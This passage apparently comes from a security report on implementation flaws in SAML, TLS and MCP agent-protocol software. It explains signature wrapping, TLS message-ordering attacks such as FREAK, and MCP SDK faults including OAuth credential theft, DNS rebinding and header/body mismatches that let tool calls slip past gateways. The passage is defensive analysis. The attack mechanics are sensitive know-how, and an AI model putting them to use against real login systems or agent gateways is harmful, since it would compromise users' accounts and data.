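Much of this history recurred within one year in authentik, an open-source login server. In February, its maintainers disclosed in *CVE-2026-25922* that, under some settings, an attacker could put a forged assertion before the signed one and the server would use the forgery. authentik's *CVE-2026-47201* described another case of wrapping in May. Two other flaws involved comments. *CVE-2026-40165*, in MITRE's public catalogue of vulnerabilities, describes one in which a comment shortened the username. authentik's *CVE-2026-57580 / GHSA-35v6-hv2g-6992* describes another that remained after the first was fixed, but it affected only servers with non-default settings for matching users to accounts.

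These faults no longer seem hard to find. Cyber Security News' *Claude AI Finds SAML Security Flaws* (2026) reports that a researcher at Oblique Security gave Anthropic's Claude Opus a description of the attacker and let it explore SAML software without pointing it to known bugs. It produced complete login bypasses in four projects. Three used signature wrapping, and the fourth used authentik's second comment flaw. In September, a newsletter from PentesterLab (2026) described signature wrapping in software from Cleo, which checked the response's structure but ignored the errors and continued with the first assertion it found.

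### Is the standard to blame?

Matt Schwager of the security firm Trail of Bits argues in *SAML* (2026) that the protocol is beyond saving. He faults XML, the conversion to canonical form, signatures placed inside the content they sign, and a design that has become too rigid to improve, and he recommends moving to OpenID Connect. Ulysse Carion, co-founder of a company that sells SAML login software, puts the central complaint more simply in *Ruby-SAML pwned by XML signature wrapping attacks* (2024), arguing that a signature should cover a string of bytes sent alongside it. XML Signature instead covers parts of a document tree, so every developer has to write code to work out which parts, and the bugs occur in that code.

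SAML's design made this worse. It requires signatures to refer to elements by ID. Somorovsky and colleagues note that this makes wrapping possible, though they also cite work showing that references by position don't completely prevent it. SAML also allows any number of assertions in a response and arbitrary content in several places, so an attacker who has displaced the genuine assertion has somewhere to put it.

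Some developers got it right. SharePoint and SimpleSAMLphp resisted every test in 2012, and PortSwigger names two tools, the XMLSec Library and Shibboleth's xmlsectool, that weren't vulnerable to its canonicalization attack. Several of the failures were plain mistakes. No reading of the standard justifies skipping the check when the signature is missing, and OIOSAML, OpenAM and Salesforce accepted forged messages that broke SAML's rules about where a signature belongs. But Higgins, Axis2 and IBM's XS40 accepted forgeries whose signatures were placed just as the standard prescribes.

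Even an established SAML project with a good record can turn out to have a serious flaw. On November 30, 2026, CESNET's *Shibboleth Service Provider fixes a critical vulnerability* announced that an outsider could forge a login from any trusted identity provider in every version since 2.0.0 with the default settings. The announcement doesn't give the cause, so this may not be another case of wrapping.

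The careful developers also achieved safety partly by rejecting things that the standard allows. GitHub collected responses from the identity providers its customers use, two of which accounted for nearly 85% of the traffic, and wrote a much stricter format that allows only what appears in real messages. It accepts exactly one assertion, and signatures only in the expected places. GitHub then ran Ruby-SAML alongside its own older library and accepted a login only if both approved it. Each library does the whole check, so an attacker needs a flaw in both that the same message can exploit. The arrangement that failed inside Ruby-SAML was different because each parser did only half of one check. Running both libraries means maintaining a second one, which has memory bugs of its own.

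GitHub's software would fail a conformance test that sent a legal response with two assertions, so the standard seems partly to blame. Unrelated teams made the same mistake in Java, PHP, Ruby and other languages over 14 years, and the surest way to avoid it was to implement less than the standard describes. The mistake also falls outside the conformance gap as Sun and colleagues define it for MCP, because their rules cover the messages that programs exchange, not how one part of a program passes its result to another.

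### Acting on the data that passed the check

Software must act on exactly the data it verified. For SAML, GitHub says that a program should take information only from the part of the message it has verified. A verifying function should therefore return the verified data, not just "true", and later code should have no access to the original message. The verifying code and the later code must also interpret the same text the same way, or a comment can still shorten a username.

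Even this can fail at the last step, when the service looks up the account. Drupal's *SAML Authentication* (2026), a December 2 advisory, describes a login module for the Drupal web publishing system that could match a remote user to a local account by email address. Some databases ignore accents when they compare text, so two different addresses could match, and an attacker could log in as another user without altering the signed message.

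Programs can make the same mistake with formats other than XML whenever a message contains the same information in two places. MCP requests, for example, repeat part of the body in the headers.

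## Why did TLS programs accept messages in the wrong order?

OAuth, SAML and both agent protocols depend on an encrypted connection, which Transport Layer Security (TLS, formerly SSL) usually provides. When the office manager's assistant sends a letter to the translation agency, TLS should ensure that the program at the other end belongs to the agency and that nobody in between can read or change the letter. In 2015 two research teams showed that several widely used TLS libraries could lose these protections. Their cryptography worked, but the libraries accepted well-formed messages at points where the protocol didn't allow them.

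### What each message contributes

Every connection starts with a handshake, in which the two programs agree on algorithms and keys. In TLS 1.2, the newest version at the time, it usually went like this:

1. The client sends a hello with the newest version it supports and a list of cipher suites, which are combinations of algorithms.
2. The server picks a version and a cipher suite and sends its certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms the server's name and public key. With many cipher suites it adds a fresh key for this connection and signs it with the private key that matches the certificate.
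3. The client checks what it has received and sends its half of the key exchange. Both sides can now compute the same secret.
4. The client sends ChangeCipherSpec, which announces that it will encrypt everything from then on. It follows this with Finished, a hash of all the handshake messages so far, keyed with the shared secret.
5. The server replies with its own ChangeCipherSpec and Finished, and the two programs can exchange data.

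A server may also ask the client for a certificate. The client must then prove that it holds the certificate's private key by sending CertificateVerify, a signature over the handshake. Certificates are public, so without this signature anyone could present somebody else's.

A TLS program tracks the handshake with a state machine, which defines the messages allowed in each state and the state that follows each message. If the program lets the other side skip ChangeCipherSpec, it may then accept unencrypted data. If it lets a client skip CertificateVerify, it cannot verify the client's identity. If it accepts a repeated certificate message, the second certificate might replace the one it has already checked.

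The Finished message should expose most tampering, because the two sides' hashes of the handshake differ if an attacker has changed a message. But the hash leaves out ChangeCipherSpec, which is not officially a handshake message. The hash also depends on the shared secret, so it doesn't protect the handshake if the attacker knows the secret or the program never computed one.

### How two correct machines become a wrong one

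*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) explains the cause with a made-up example. A client supports one cipher suite, in which it sends a hello, receives message A and then B, and sends Finished. Its developer then adds a second suite, in which the client receives C and then D instead. The code for the hello and Finished already exists, so the developer changes the middle to accept A or C, followed by B or D.

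The client now accepts A followed by B for one suite and C followed by D for the other, so ordinary tests will pass. But it also accepts A followed by D, and C followed by B, which neither suite allows. The number of invalid sequences grows quickly with more suites and longer sequences. Merging three suites of three messages each in the same way would allow 27 sequences, only three of them correct.

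Beurdouche and colleagues argue that the extra sequences can do harm because, until the client checks the hashes in Finished, it is running a protocol that nobody has analyzed. An honest server never sends these sequences, and the hashes won't match if an attacker swaps B for D. But before that check, the code that handles D may use a value that C should have filled in, or the client may have skipped the step that established who the server was.

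Real TLS had many more branches than this. After 20 years of additions, it had several versions, dozens of cipher suites, optional client certificates and a short handshake for resuming earlier sessions. Separate documents defined many of these features, and most were well understood on their own, but no standard defined the combined state machine, so each library's developers had to work it out themselves. A later version of *A messy state of the union* points out that a state machine that is too strict may fail to connect to other software, while one that is too liberal may be insecure.

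### Skipping, hopping and repeating

To test real libraries, Beurdouche and colleagues built a combined state machine from the standards and used it to generate message sequences they call deviant. A deviant sequence is valid until its last message, which the standards don't allow at that point. A correct program should accept the earlier messages and reject the last one.

There are infinitely many invalid message sequences, so the researchers tested only those made in one of three ways: leaving out a required message, jumping from one valid handshake into the middle of another, or repeating an earlier message. If a library didn't respond with an error, they flagged it and read its source code to find out why.

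| Library | Client: sequences flagged | Server: sequences flagged | Most serious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java's built-in library | 6 of 71 | 46 of 94 | Attacker could pose as any server |
| CyaSSL | 19 of 41 | 20 of 47 | Attacker could pose as any server, or as any user with a certificate |
| Mono | 32 of 35 | 34 of 38 | Attacker could pose as any user with a certificate |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 3 of 83 | 6 of 94 | Client could accept a breakable key |
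| Apple's SecureTransport | 3 of 83 | Not tested | Client could accept a breakable key |
| NSS (used by Firefox) | 9 of 83 | Not tested | Stolen server keys could expose some past traffic |
| GnuTLS | 0 of 83 | 2 of 94 | Only a minor deviation |

The researchers also tested miTLS, a library with a mathematical proof of correctness, and found no deviations. Six of the eight libraries had serious flaws, which they turned into ten attacks. The number of flagged deviations is a poor guide to danger, since some programs are flagged merely for reporting an error late. Java's client had only six flagged deviations, but its flaw was among the worst.

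The Java client let a server skip from its certificate straight to Finished. The two sides had no shared secret yet, but the client treated the missing secret as an empty one, so anyone could compute the expected hash. The client then showed a valid certificate for the right website while sending its data unencrypted to whoever had answered. CyaSSL had a similar flaw. It calculated the expected hash only when it received ChangeCipherSpec, so if that message never came, it compared Finished with memory it had not yet filled.

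Java's server had a more ordinary bug in its check on message order. The check required message numbers to rise, but TLS gives CertificateVerify a lower number than the message before it. The developers wrote an exception for this case but used "and" where they needed "or", so the check let through many sequences it should have stopped.

### A weak key from the 1990s

The best-known of the ten attacks, FREAK, used cipher suites that US export rules had once kept weak by limiting their RSA keys to 512 bits. The US relaxed the rules in 2000 and browsers had stopped offering these suites, but the libraries still contained the code for them.

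The server sends a short temporary key in an export handshake but not in an ordinary RSA handshake, where the client uses the strong key in the certificate. OpenSSL and SecureTransport clients accepted a temporary key even in an ordinary handshake and used that weak key instead of the strong one. An attacker on the network could therefore alter the negotiation so that the server used an export suite while the client used an ordinary one.

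The Finished message contains a hash that should have revealed the altered negotiation. But the weak key protected the secret used to compute that hash, so an attacker who had broken the key could forge the hash. Breaking a key took a few hours on rented computers, and many servers each kept the same temporary key for days. Internet scans at the time suggested that over 25% of HTTPS servers still supported export suites. Microsoft's and IBM's libraries had the same flaw, and the vulnerable programs included Safari, Chrome and Internet Explorer.

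The repairs were uneven. CyaSSL redesigned its state machine and Mono replaced its whole implementation. Oracle fixed the flaw that let an attacker pose as any server, but Java's server still accepted 34 of the forbidden sequences, down from 46.

### Learning a program's state machine from its replies

The other 2015 study didn't need a reference machine. De Ruiter and Poll, in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, worked out each library's state machine by sending it messages and recording the replies. The method treats the program as a closed box, and goes roughly as follows:

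1. The researchers choose a small set of message types and write a harness, a program that turns each type into a real TLS message and sorts the replies into types.
2. A learning algorithm sends many short sequences, resetting the program before each one.
3. The algorithm compares what happens after different histories. If every continuation it has tried gets the same replies after history *u* as after history *v*, it treats them as leading to the same state.
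4. Once the observations fit together, the algorithm proposes a state machine and predicts the replies to sequences it has not tried.
5. It tests these predictions. A wrong one means that the proposed machine is missing a distinction, so the algorithm goes back to step 2. If it finds no wrong prediction, it stops.

Learning the state machine of one version of GnuTLS took nine minutes. The algorithm used 456 queries to build a machine with seven states and 1,347 to check it. The result is guaranteed to be right only if the real machine has at most a fixed number of states more than the learned one (two, in these tests). De Ruiter and Poll note that the tests would miss a backdoor that opened after 100 repetitions of a message.

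A person then has to check the resulting diagram for states and paths that shouldn't exist. An older version of GnuTLS had 12 states instead of seven, because a heartbeat (a message that keeps a connection alive) sent the program into a parallel copy of the handshake. The heartbeat erased the stored messages that Finished was supposed to cover. An attacker who made both sides erase them at the same moment could have tampered with the earlier negotiation unnoticed, though the timing would have been difficult.

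De Ruiter and Poll found new flaws in three of nine implementations: GnuTLS, Java and OpenSSL. Both teams independently found that Java's server accepted unencrypted data if the client left out ChangeCipherSpec. They reported different faults in OpenSSL 1.0.1j. De Ruiter and Poll found that an extra ChangeCipherSpec after the handshake made OpenSSL use the same keys in both directions. They didn't find FREAK, because this kind of test covers only the messages its designers include, and their harness had no export suites.

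All nine implementations had different state machines. Many of these differences were harmless, such as the choice of error message, but de Ruiter and Poll argue that a security protocol's standard should include a state machine, so that developers don't each have to derive one from English prose. OpenSSL's state machine shrank from 16 states to 11, then 10, then 7 over the four versions they tested. Janssen (2021), in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, later used differences between state machines to tell apart versions of two major implementations.

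### When messages may really arrive out of order

Rejecting every unexpected message is harder in DTLS, a variant of TLS for networks that can lose or reorder packets. Video calls and small connected devices often use DTLS. A message that arrives early may be an attack, or the network may have delivered packets out of order, so most DTLS programs continue after an unexpected message.

In *Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing*, Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues (2020) learned the state machines of 13 DTLS servers and found four serious vulnerabilities. In the newest version of Java's library, a client could log in with someone else's certificate without proving that it held the private key. The flaw also affected ordinary TLS, where some websites identify their users by certificates on smart cards. Mono and CyaSSL had the same kind of flaw five years earlier.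 The Java flaw appeared only when the server required client certificates, a setting de Ruiter and Poll had not used in their server tests. Scandium, another DTLS library, let clients omit ChangeCipherSpec and then accepted unencrypted messages, much as Java had in 2015.

### Certificates that nobody checked properly

Even when messages arrive in the right order, the office manager isn't protected if her assistant accepts the wrong certificate at step 3. A client has to check that a chain of signatures links the certificate to an authority the client trusts, and that the certificate names the server the client meant to reach. Anyone can get a valid certificate for their own domain, so the signatures alone don't show that the certificate belongs to the intended server.

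*The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar et al., 2012) examined software other than web browsers and found that the TLS libraries were mostly correct but that applications used them wrongly. One of Amazon's payment libraries tried to turn on the name check by setting an option in cURL, the library it relied on, to "true". The option needed the number 2, and cURL treated "true" as 1, which turned the check off. PayPal introduced the same bug while fixing an earlier one. Other vulnerable programs included Chase's banking app for Android and the payment modules of several online shops.

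Georgiev and colleagues put most of the blame on libraries that exposed low-level settings instead of offering developers a secure connection as a single option. That seems fair for cURL's option, which was safe by default and became unsafe when developers tried to strengthen it. But the libraries' design doesn't excuse developers who deliberately turned off certificate checks and told users that the connection was protected.

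Two years later, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues showed in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* that the libraries themselves also had faults. They cut up 243,246 real certificates, recombined the parts into 8,127,600 artificial ones, and tested eight libraries on them. All eight were supposed to follow the same rules, so any difference in their results probably meant an error. The team found 208 kinds of difference and traced them to 15 causes. MatrixSSL, for example, let anyone with a certificate in an old format act as a certificate authority and issue certificates for any website.

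This method can't find a mistake that all eight libraries share, and some disagreements only reflect choices that the standard leaves open. But the method uncovered errors that no real certificate in the collection would have triggered. A later project, *X.509-Anvil*, tested certificate checks in ten TLS servers with over 170 test templates and again found violations of the standard.

### Testing the rules themselves

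Maehren, Nieting and colleagues tested TLS programs more broadly in *TLS-Anvil* (2022). They wrote a test template for each mandatory requirement in the TLS standards that they could check from outside the program. Their tool ran each template with many combinations of settings, such as the cipher suite and the way the sender splits messages into pieces, because some bugs appear only in certain combinations. For example, a flaw in MatrixSSL that could help an attacker decrypt traffic affected only one family of cipher suites.

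Across 13 libraries the tests exposed 239 issues:

| Type of issue | Number |
|---|---|
| Immediately exploitable | 3 |
| Affects the cryptography of a session | 5 |
| May prevent a connection to correct software | 15 |
| Wrong or missing error message | 116 |
| Other departures from the standards | 100 |

All three exploitable flaws were in MatrixSSL and wolfSSL, the current name of CyaSSL. OpenSSL, NSS and Google's BoringSSL had only minor issues. LibreSSL, which began as a copy of OpenSSL, had a bug very similar to the one de Ruiter and Poll reported in 2015. An extra ChangeCipherSpec message made it use one key in both directions. OpenSSL had fixed its version of the bug seven years earlier.

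The standards' wording limited what Maehren and colleagues could test. The TLS 1.2 standard never uses a mandatory keyword for checking the code that protects each message from tampering or for verifying the server's signature, though TLS can't be secure without both. Many rules also apply only to the sender of a message and don't specify what the recipient should do if the sender breaks them, so a library could accept a forbidden message without clearly violating the standard. The team withdrew 18 templates after developers convinced them that their reading of the standards was too strict.

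### TLS 1.3 as a test case

TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, addressed many of these problems. Its designers removed the old RSA key exchange and renegotiation (a second handshake within a connection). ChangeCipherSpec no longer has a function, although programs may still send it for compatibility with old network equipment, and the recipient has to ignore it. The standard includes informal diagrams of the client's and server's states. Several research groups analyzed drafts with mathematical proofs and automated tools, and the designers made changes in response.

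Another aim was to stop version downgrades, in which an attacker gets two modern programs to use an old version of the protocol. Before 2015, many browsers retried a failed connection with an older version, because some servers broke when offered a newer one. An attacker could block the first attempts until the browser fell back. The final handshake was then a normal one, so the Finished check passed. The POODLE attack of 2014 used this behavior to force browsers down to SSL 3.0, a version from 1996.

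A server that supports TLS 1.3 but receives a request for an older version must put a fixed marker in the random value it sends. A client that supports TLS 1.3 must end the handshake if it finds the marker. In most TLS 1.2 handshakes the server signs this value, so an attacker can't remove the marker without invalidating the signature. The old RSA key exchange has no such signature, so the marker gives no protection there.

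The new design of TLS 1.3 didn't prevent new implementation flaws. Maehren and colleagues found that wolfSSL's TLS 1.3 client accepted a server that sent an empty list of certificates. The client then ignored the signature that should have proved the server's identity, so an attacker could pose as any server. The standard requires the client to end the connection in this case. Other researchers had already reported the flaw, and wolfSSL's developers fixed it. An error in MatrixSSL's TLS 1.3 code could send the client into an endless loop, and OpenSSL allowed a server to ask for a new hello repeatedly, although the standard permits only one such request. A proof about the protocol assumes that programs perform its checks, so it couldn't have caught any of these flaws.

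TLS 1.3 also made the merging problem larger for a while, since most servers added it to TLS 1.2 instead of replacing it. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues learned the state machines of 1,304 live internet domains for *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (2025). About 70% supported TLS 1.3, but only 18 domains had dropped TLS 1.2, and 606 still offered the old RSA key exchange. A program with the simpler handshake therefore usually still contains the complicated one as well.

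### Have the flaws become rarer?

Serious ordering flaws seem to have become rarer in the major libraries. In 2015, six of the eight libraries that Beurdouche and colleagues tested had them. In 2022, three of 239 issues across 13 libraries were immediately exploitable, and none of the three was in the most popular libraries. *An Extended Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing* covered OpenSSL, MbedTLS, LibreSSL and wolfSSL and found departures from the standard but no major security flaw. Meanwhile, the tests had become more demanding, going from at most 12 types of message in De Ruiter and Poll's work to as many as 60 in the 2025 study.

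The results for live servers were similar. Only 33 of the 1,304 domains had a path that left the correct handshake without an error, although 465 silently ignored some messages that they should have rejected. Two domains leaked information that could help an attacker decrypt traffic. The internet as a whole probably does worse, because the researchers chose domains from companies that pay outsiders to report bugs. The learning process also failed to finish on most of the servers they tried.

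Eleven domains, all apparently running Citrix NetScaler, accepted two client hellos in a row. Both affected the negotiation, but the server left the first one out of the hash in the Finished message. An attacker could insert a hello before the real one and change the terms of the connection without either side noticing. NetScaler is a closed-source commercial product, and nobody had found the flaw by testing the open-source libraries. OpenSSL had left out the first hello in much the same way in 2015.

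## Have the same faults appeared in agent protocol software?

The same faults have appeared, at least in MCP software. Since 2025, MCP clients have sent login credentials to the wrong place, programs have read the same message in different ways, and servers have run without checks that the specification required. The evidence comes mainly from advisories, public notices in which maintainers describe a flaw and its fix. An advisory shows that a flaw existed but rarely whether anyone exploited it. These advisories don't show whether A2A's developers have made the same mistakes.

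### Credentials sent to the wrong place

When the office manager's assistant has to log in to the accounting server, that server's reply names the authorization server to use. The address where the assistant sends its credentials therefore comes from a program it may have no reason to trust. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes how MCP's official Python SDK didn't always check that reply. A malicious MCP server could name the attacker's own login service, or supply login details that named the real service but sent the credentials elsewhere. The client then sent the attacker its secret, the authorization code, and the PKCE value that should make a stolen code useless.

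The mix-up attack that Fett and colleagues found in 2016 ended the same way. In a test, Cycode, the security company that reported the Python flaw, used the stolen credentials to get a valid token from the real service. An ordinary login still required the user's approval, but she saw the genuine login page. The attack needed no approval against two of the SDK's login components, which are for programs that log in without a person.

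The flaw affected clients built on versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, and the maintainers fixed it in 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 in September 2026. Part of this behaviour was already forbidden by RFC 8414, a standard for the document in which an authorization server lists its addresses. The standard requires a client to check that the document names the server the client asked about. When the Model Context Protocol project proposed adding this check to its own rules, it noted that the check was already mandatory.

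But that check only catches login details that name one service and come from another, so an attacker's login service can pass by giving accurate details about itself. To stop that, the client must already have a record of which service its credentials belong to. The Model Context Protocol project similarly warns that its newer check on the login reply offers no protection if the client got the expected identity from an unvalidated source.

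This is why upgrading changes nothing for the two components that work without a person until the developer names the right login service in a setting called `issuer`. Version 1.30.0 warns developers who leave the setting out, but Python hides that kind of warning by default.

Credentials also leaked through redirects. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains five flaws that the maintainers of the TypeScript SDK disclosed on one day in October 2026. In one of them, clients that followed a redirect to another domain also sent it the keys in their custom headers. With two types of redirect, they sent the request body again too, which during a login could contain the client's secret. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists the same fault in the Python SDK. Fett and colleagues' attack on passwords also relied on a redirect that causes the request body to be sent again, but there a browser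 sent it. The TypeScript SDK fixed the flaw in versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 by following redirects only within the same site.

The most familiar OAuth mistake, a missing check on the redirect URI, appeared in Cloudflare's login library workers-oauth-provider. According to Cloudflare's 2025 advisory for CVE-2025-4143, versions before 0.0.5 compared the redirect URI when a client redeemed a code but not when the login began. The check at the start of login matters more because the browser has already delivered the code by the time the client redeems it. An attacker could impersonate a user if the application skipped the approval page for people who had approved the same client before. OAuth had required the missing check for years. The library's author wrote that he had known about it and thought about it a lot, then forgot to put it in the code, so clearer wording in the standard would not have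 helped him.

GitHub's *Missing validation of redirect_uri on OAuth callback handler* (November 2025) recorded a related fault in Cloudflare's demonstration apps for MCP. The code that received the login reply did not check that the redirect URI matched the one in the original request. Cloudflare fixed the fault in a single code change, and all earlier versions were vulnerable. Faults in demonstration code matter because developers often start by copying it.

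Another 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-6514, was in mcp-remote, a program that connects applications designed for local servers to remote ones. The server sent mcp-remote the address of a login page, and mcp-remote asked the operating system to open the page. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 did this unsafely, so a malicious server could run commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw. Like the SAML flaws, it falls outside the conformance gap, because it concerns how a program handles an address on its own machine. GitLab's list includes a milder flaw of this kind in the Python SDK. A server could put an address in the schema for a tool's results, and the client would fetch whatever was there, even a file on the user's computer.

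### Servers that are also login clients

Under MCP's rules, an MCP server guards a resource and accepts tokens issued by an authorization server. But many MCP servers wrap an older service that has its own login. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains that such a server acts as an authorization server to MCP clients and as a single OAuth client to the older service. Obsidian's researchers blame this arrangement for flaws that let an attacker take over accounts at several well-known organisations after one click.

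The wrapper creates the same danger as the login brokers that Würtele and colleagues describe, because an attacker's application can benefit from the approval the office manager gave for her own assistant. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* had already described this danger in June 2025 under its traditional name, the confused deputy problem.

Nine months later, the fault appeared in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, where it required a combination of FastMCP's behaviour and GitHub's. According to GitHub's *GHSA-RWW4-4W9C-7733* (2026), FastMCP's login proxy did not verify the user's consent when GitHub returned an authorization code, and GitHub skips its consent page for clients that the user has authorized before.

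EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* reports that on December 1, 2026, the security group Salt Labs described further cases, with separate login weaknesses at a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service. Salt Labs didn't name any of the three, so its findings are hard to check. The article's headline refers to dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself as an OAuth client without a developer's involvement. MCP deprecated this feature in July 2026, as Dhamsania (2026) notes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, but deprecated features can stay in use for a long time.

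### Tokens for somebody else

In versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 and 2.0.0 to 2.2.0, the official TypeScript SDK for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not check whether a token was meant for the server that received it, although the protocol's *Security Considerations* requires servers to do so. Cornelißen explains that if a company's authorization server issued tokens for several services, the MCP server would accept a valid token for any of them.

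Whether the SDK broke the rule is debatable, because the MUST applies to servers and a developer could always have checked the token's intended recipient in the SDK's token verification function. The maintainers still published the omission as a vulnerability in the SDK. That seems right, since a developer who turns on a library's login check will probably assume it covers the most important rule about tokens.

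Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 include the check, but it is off by default. To use it, a developer has to tell the SDK which recipient to expect and also return the recipient named in each token. If the developer does only the first, the server refuses every request.

FastMCP had a version of the problem in how it issued tokens. The client states which MCP server it wants a token for. GitHub's *GHSA-5H2M-4Q8J-PQPJ* (2026) describes how the login proxy ignored this and labelled the token with a general address from its own settings, so the token could work at other servers too. A careful check by the receiving server might not have helped, because the label was wrong.

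### One message, two readings

MCP messages use JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The Go programming language's standard JSON library ignores capitalization in field names, so MCP's Go SDK accepted "Method" where the message standard requires "method". The TypeScript and Python SDKs would have rejected the same message. GitHub's *GHSA-WVJ2-96WP-FQ3F* (2026) points out that this could let messages get past a gateway, a program that a company places in front of its servers to filter requests. If the gateway checks only for the exact name, it may let through a message it was meant to block, and the server would then act on it.

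This is close to what happened in Ruby-SAML, where two parsers found different signatures in one document, and the first fix was also incomplete. Version 1.3.1 of the Go SDK removed one disagreement between parsers by replacing the JSON library with one that treats field names as case-sensitive, but the new library introduced another. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Go-Sdk package* records that it ignored an invisible null character after a field name.

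The July 2026 version of MCP addresses a related risk. Each HTTP request has a body, which contains the message, and headers, which are short labelled lines in front of it. Clients must now repeat the operation's name in the headers, and the tool's name if they are calling one. Gateways can then sort or block requests without opening the body. But the tool's name now appears twice, and the two copies could differ.

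Suppose the accounting firm's gateway reads only the headers, and it lets the assistant search for invoices but not issue refunds. If a request named the search tool in its header and the refund tool in its body, the gateway would let it through and the server would issue the refund. The new version therefore requires the headers to match the body, and servers must reject requests where they don't.

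The rule works well if the server enforces it, because the server then acts on the same name that the gateway approved. But the company relying on the gateway can't tell from the gateway whether the server makes the comparison, and a server that implements only an older version of MCP isn't subject to the rule. The rule also doesn't protect a gateway that reads the body with its own parser, as the Go flaw shows.

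Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July version moved enforcement from the protocol to developers and their servers. The header rule fits that description, but older versions were hardly safer in this respect. In those versions, a gateway had to parse the body itself to identify the tool a client was calling, and its reading could differ from the server's.

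### Replies and sessions that got mixed up

An MCP client numbers its requests, and the server puts each request's number on its reply. The official TypeScript clients all count up from 0, so two clients of one server will normally use the same numbers. If the server's developer had created one server object at startup and shared it among all clients, the SDK could send one client's reply to another. Another company's assistant might then receive the list of customers who owe money to the office manager's firm.

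OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) records this leak in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the TypeScript SDK. Version 1.26.0 fixed it in February 2026, but the rewritten 2.x series had a similar fault from its first release until version 2.3.0 in October. According to Cornelißen, the example code for several official add-on packages used the same shared arrangement that caused the leak, so developers who followed the instructions probably copied the flaw.

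The Python SDK had a related fault in its sessions. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), servers matched a request to an existing session by the session identifier alone, without checking that it came from the party that had logged in to start the session. Anyone who learned the identifier could therefore send messages in that session with a different token. Version 1.27.2 fixed this. TLS servers that let a client skip CertificateVerify made a comparable mistake, because they accepted a certificate, which anyone can copy, without proof that the client held the matching private key.

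The October fix for mixed-up replies deliberately breaks vulnerable servers. Version 2.3.0 of the TypeScript SDK no longer allows the object to be shared, so an affected server fails after the update until its developer rearranges the code. The maintainers made two other fixes optional. Developers have to turn on the token check themselves and set a limit to stop a single request from exhausting a server's memory. Three of the five flaws disclosed that day therefore require work beyond installing the update. Making fixes optional avoids angering users, but many servers will be running a patched version without the protection, and a scan of version numbers won't find them.

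### A protection that was off by default

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer and require no login, because only local programs should be able to reach them. Browsers normally prevent a website from communicating freely with other servers, including those on the user's machine. In DNS rebinding, an attacker gets around this by pointing their own domain name at the user's machine, so that the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's website. A page that the manager opens in her browser could then use any tool the server offers, including any that read files or run commands.

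The server can detect this from two headers that the browser adds. Host contains the name of the site that the browser believes it is contacting, and Origin contains the name of the site whose page made the request. GitHub's *GHSA-8JXR-PR72-R468* (2026) quotes the rule from the June 2025 version of MCP, under which servers "MUST validate the Origin header on all incoming connections". Five official SDKs nevertheless left servers open to the attack:

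| SDK | Fault | Fixed in | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | Protection off by default | 1.24.0 | December 2025 |
| Python | Protection off by default | 1.23.0 | 2025 |
| Go | Protection off by default | 1.4.0 | April 2026 |
| Java | No check of Origin | 1.0.0 | April 2026 |
| Rust | No check of Host | 1.4.0 | May 2026 |

The specification clearly forbade running a server without the check, but it didn't forbid shipping an SDK with the check turned off, so developers could break the rule by accepting the default settings. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) describes this flaw in the TypeScript SDK, and OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) describes the one in Go almost identically. Both limit the danger to servers that communicate over HTTP on the user's machine without a login. Servers that exchange messages directly with a local program, without HTTP, were never at risk.

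The new defaults don't cover everyone. GitLab notes that the Python SDK's protection now turns on automatically for servers built with the SDK's simplest method and running at a local address, but developers who assemble a server from lower-level parts still have to configure it. The SDK's deprecated WebSocket connection had no setting for the check. But some Java SDK users were already protected because they had built their servers with the Spring AI framework, which checks Origin itself.

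GitHub's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026) explains that the repaired Rust SDK checks the Host header and leaves Origin for later, since a browser can't forge Host in a DNS rebinding attack. The maintainers are probably right that this stops the attack. But the specification requires an Origin check, so a server that relied only on the repaired SDK would still violate it. A conformance test that checked only for the Origin rule would give that server the same result as one with no protection.

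### How many servers ask for a login?

Advisories describe flaws in particular software versions but don't show how many running servers have them. Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, reports that 53% of 8,774 remote MCP servers had no authentication. The figure comes from one engineer's blog, so it is a rough indication at best.

Even if the 53% figure is accurate, some of those servers may not be at fault. A server that offers weather forecasts or public documentation may have no need to identify its callers, and MCP makes its login mechanism optional. Leaving out the login would be a serious fault in the manager's accounting server. Judging the figure requires knowing what each open server's tools can do and whose data they return.

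Some servers may also be open because they are old. According to Dhamsania, MCP had no authorization framework when it launched in November 2024. It adopted one based on OAuth in March 2025, and in June 2025 it required clients to state which server a token was for. Later versions changed how clients register and required them to check who sent the login reply. A server built in the first months could therefore have followed all the rules then in force with no login, or with one its developer had invented. Dhamsania also claims that MCP never standardised how callers prove who they are, which is too strong, since the same article lists the OAuth framework. More accurately, MCP standardised a method but left its use optional.

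The share of servers that check logins correctly is much harder to measure than the share that require one. A scanner can test whether a server requires a login by sending a request without credentials. But it needs a real token from the same authorization server to test whether the server accepts tokens meant for other services, and getting one usually requires an account with each company. A server built on the TypeScript SDK before October could refuse every anonymous request, and so count among the other 47%, while accepting a token issued for an unrelated service.

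### What breaks most often

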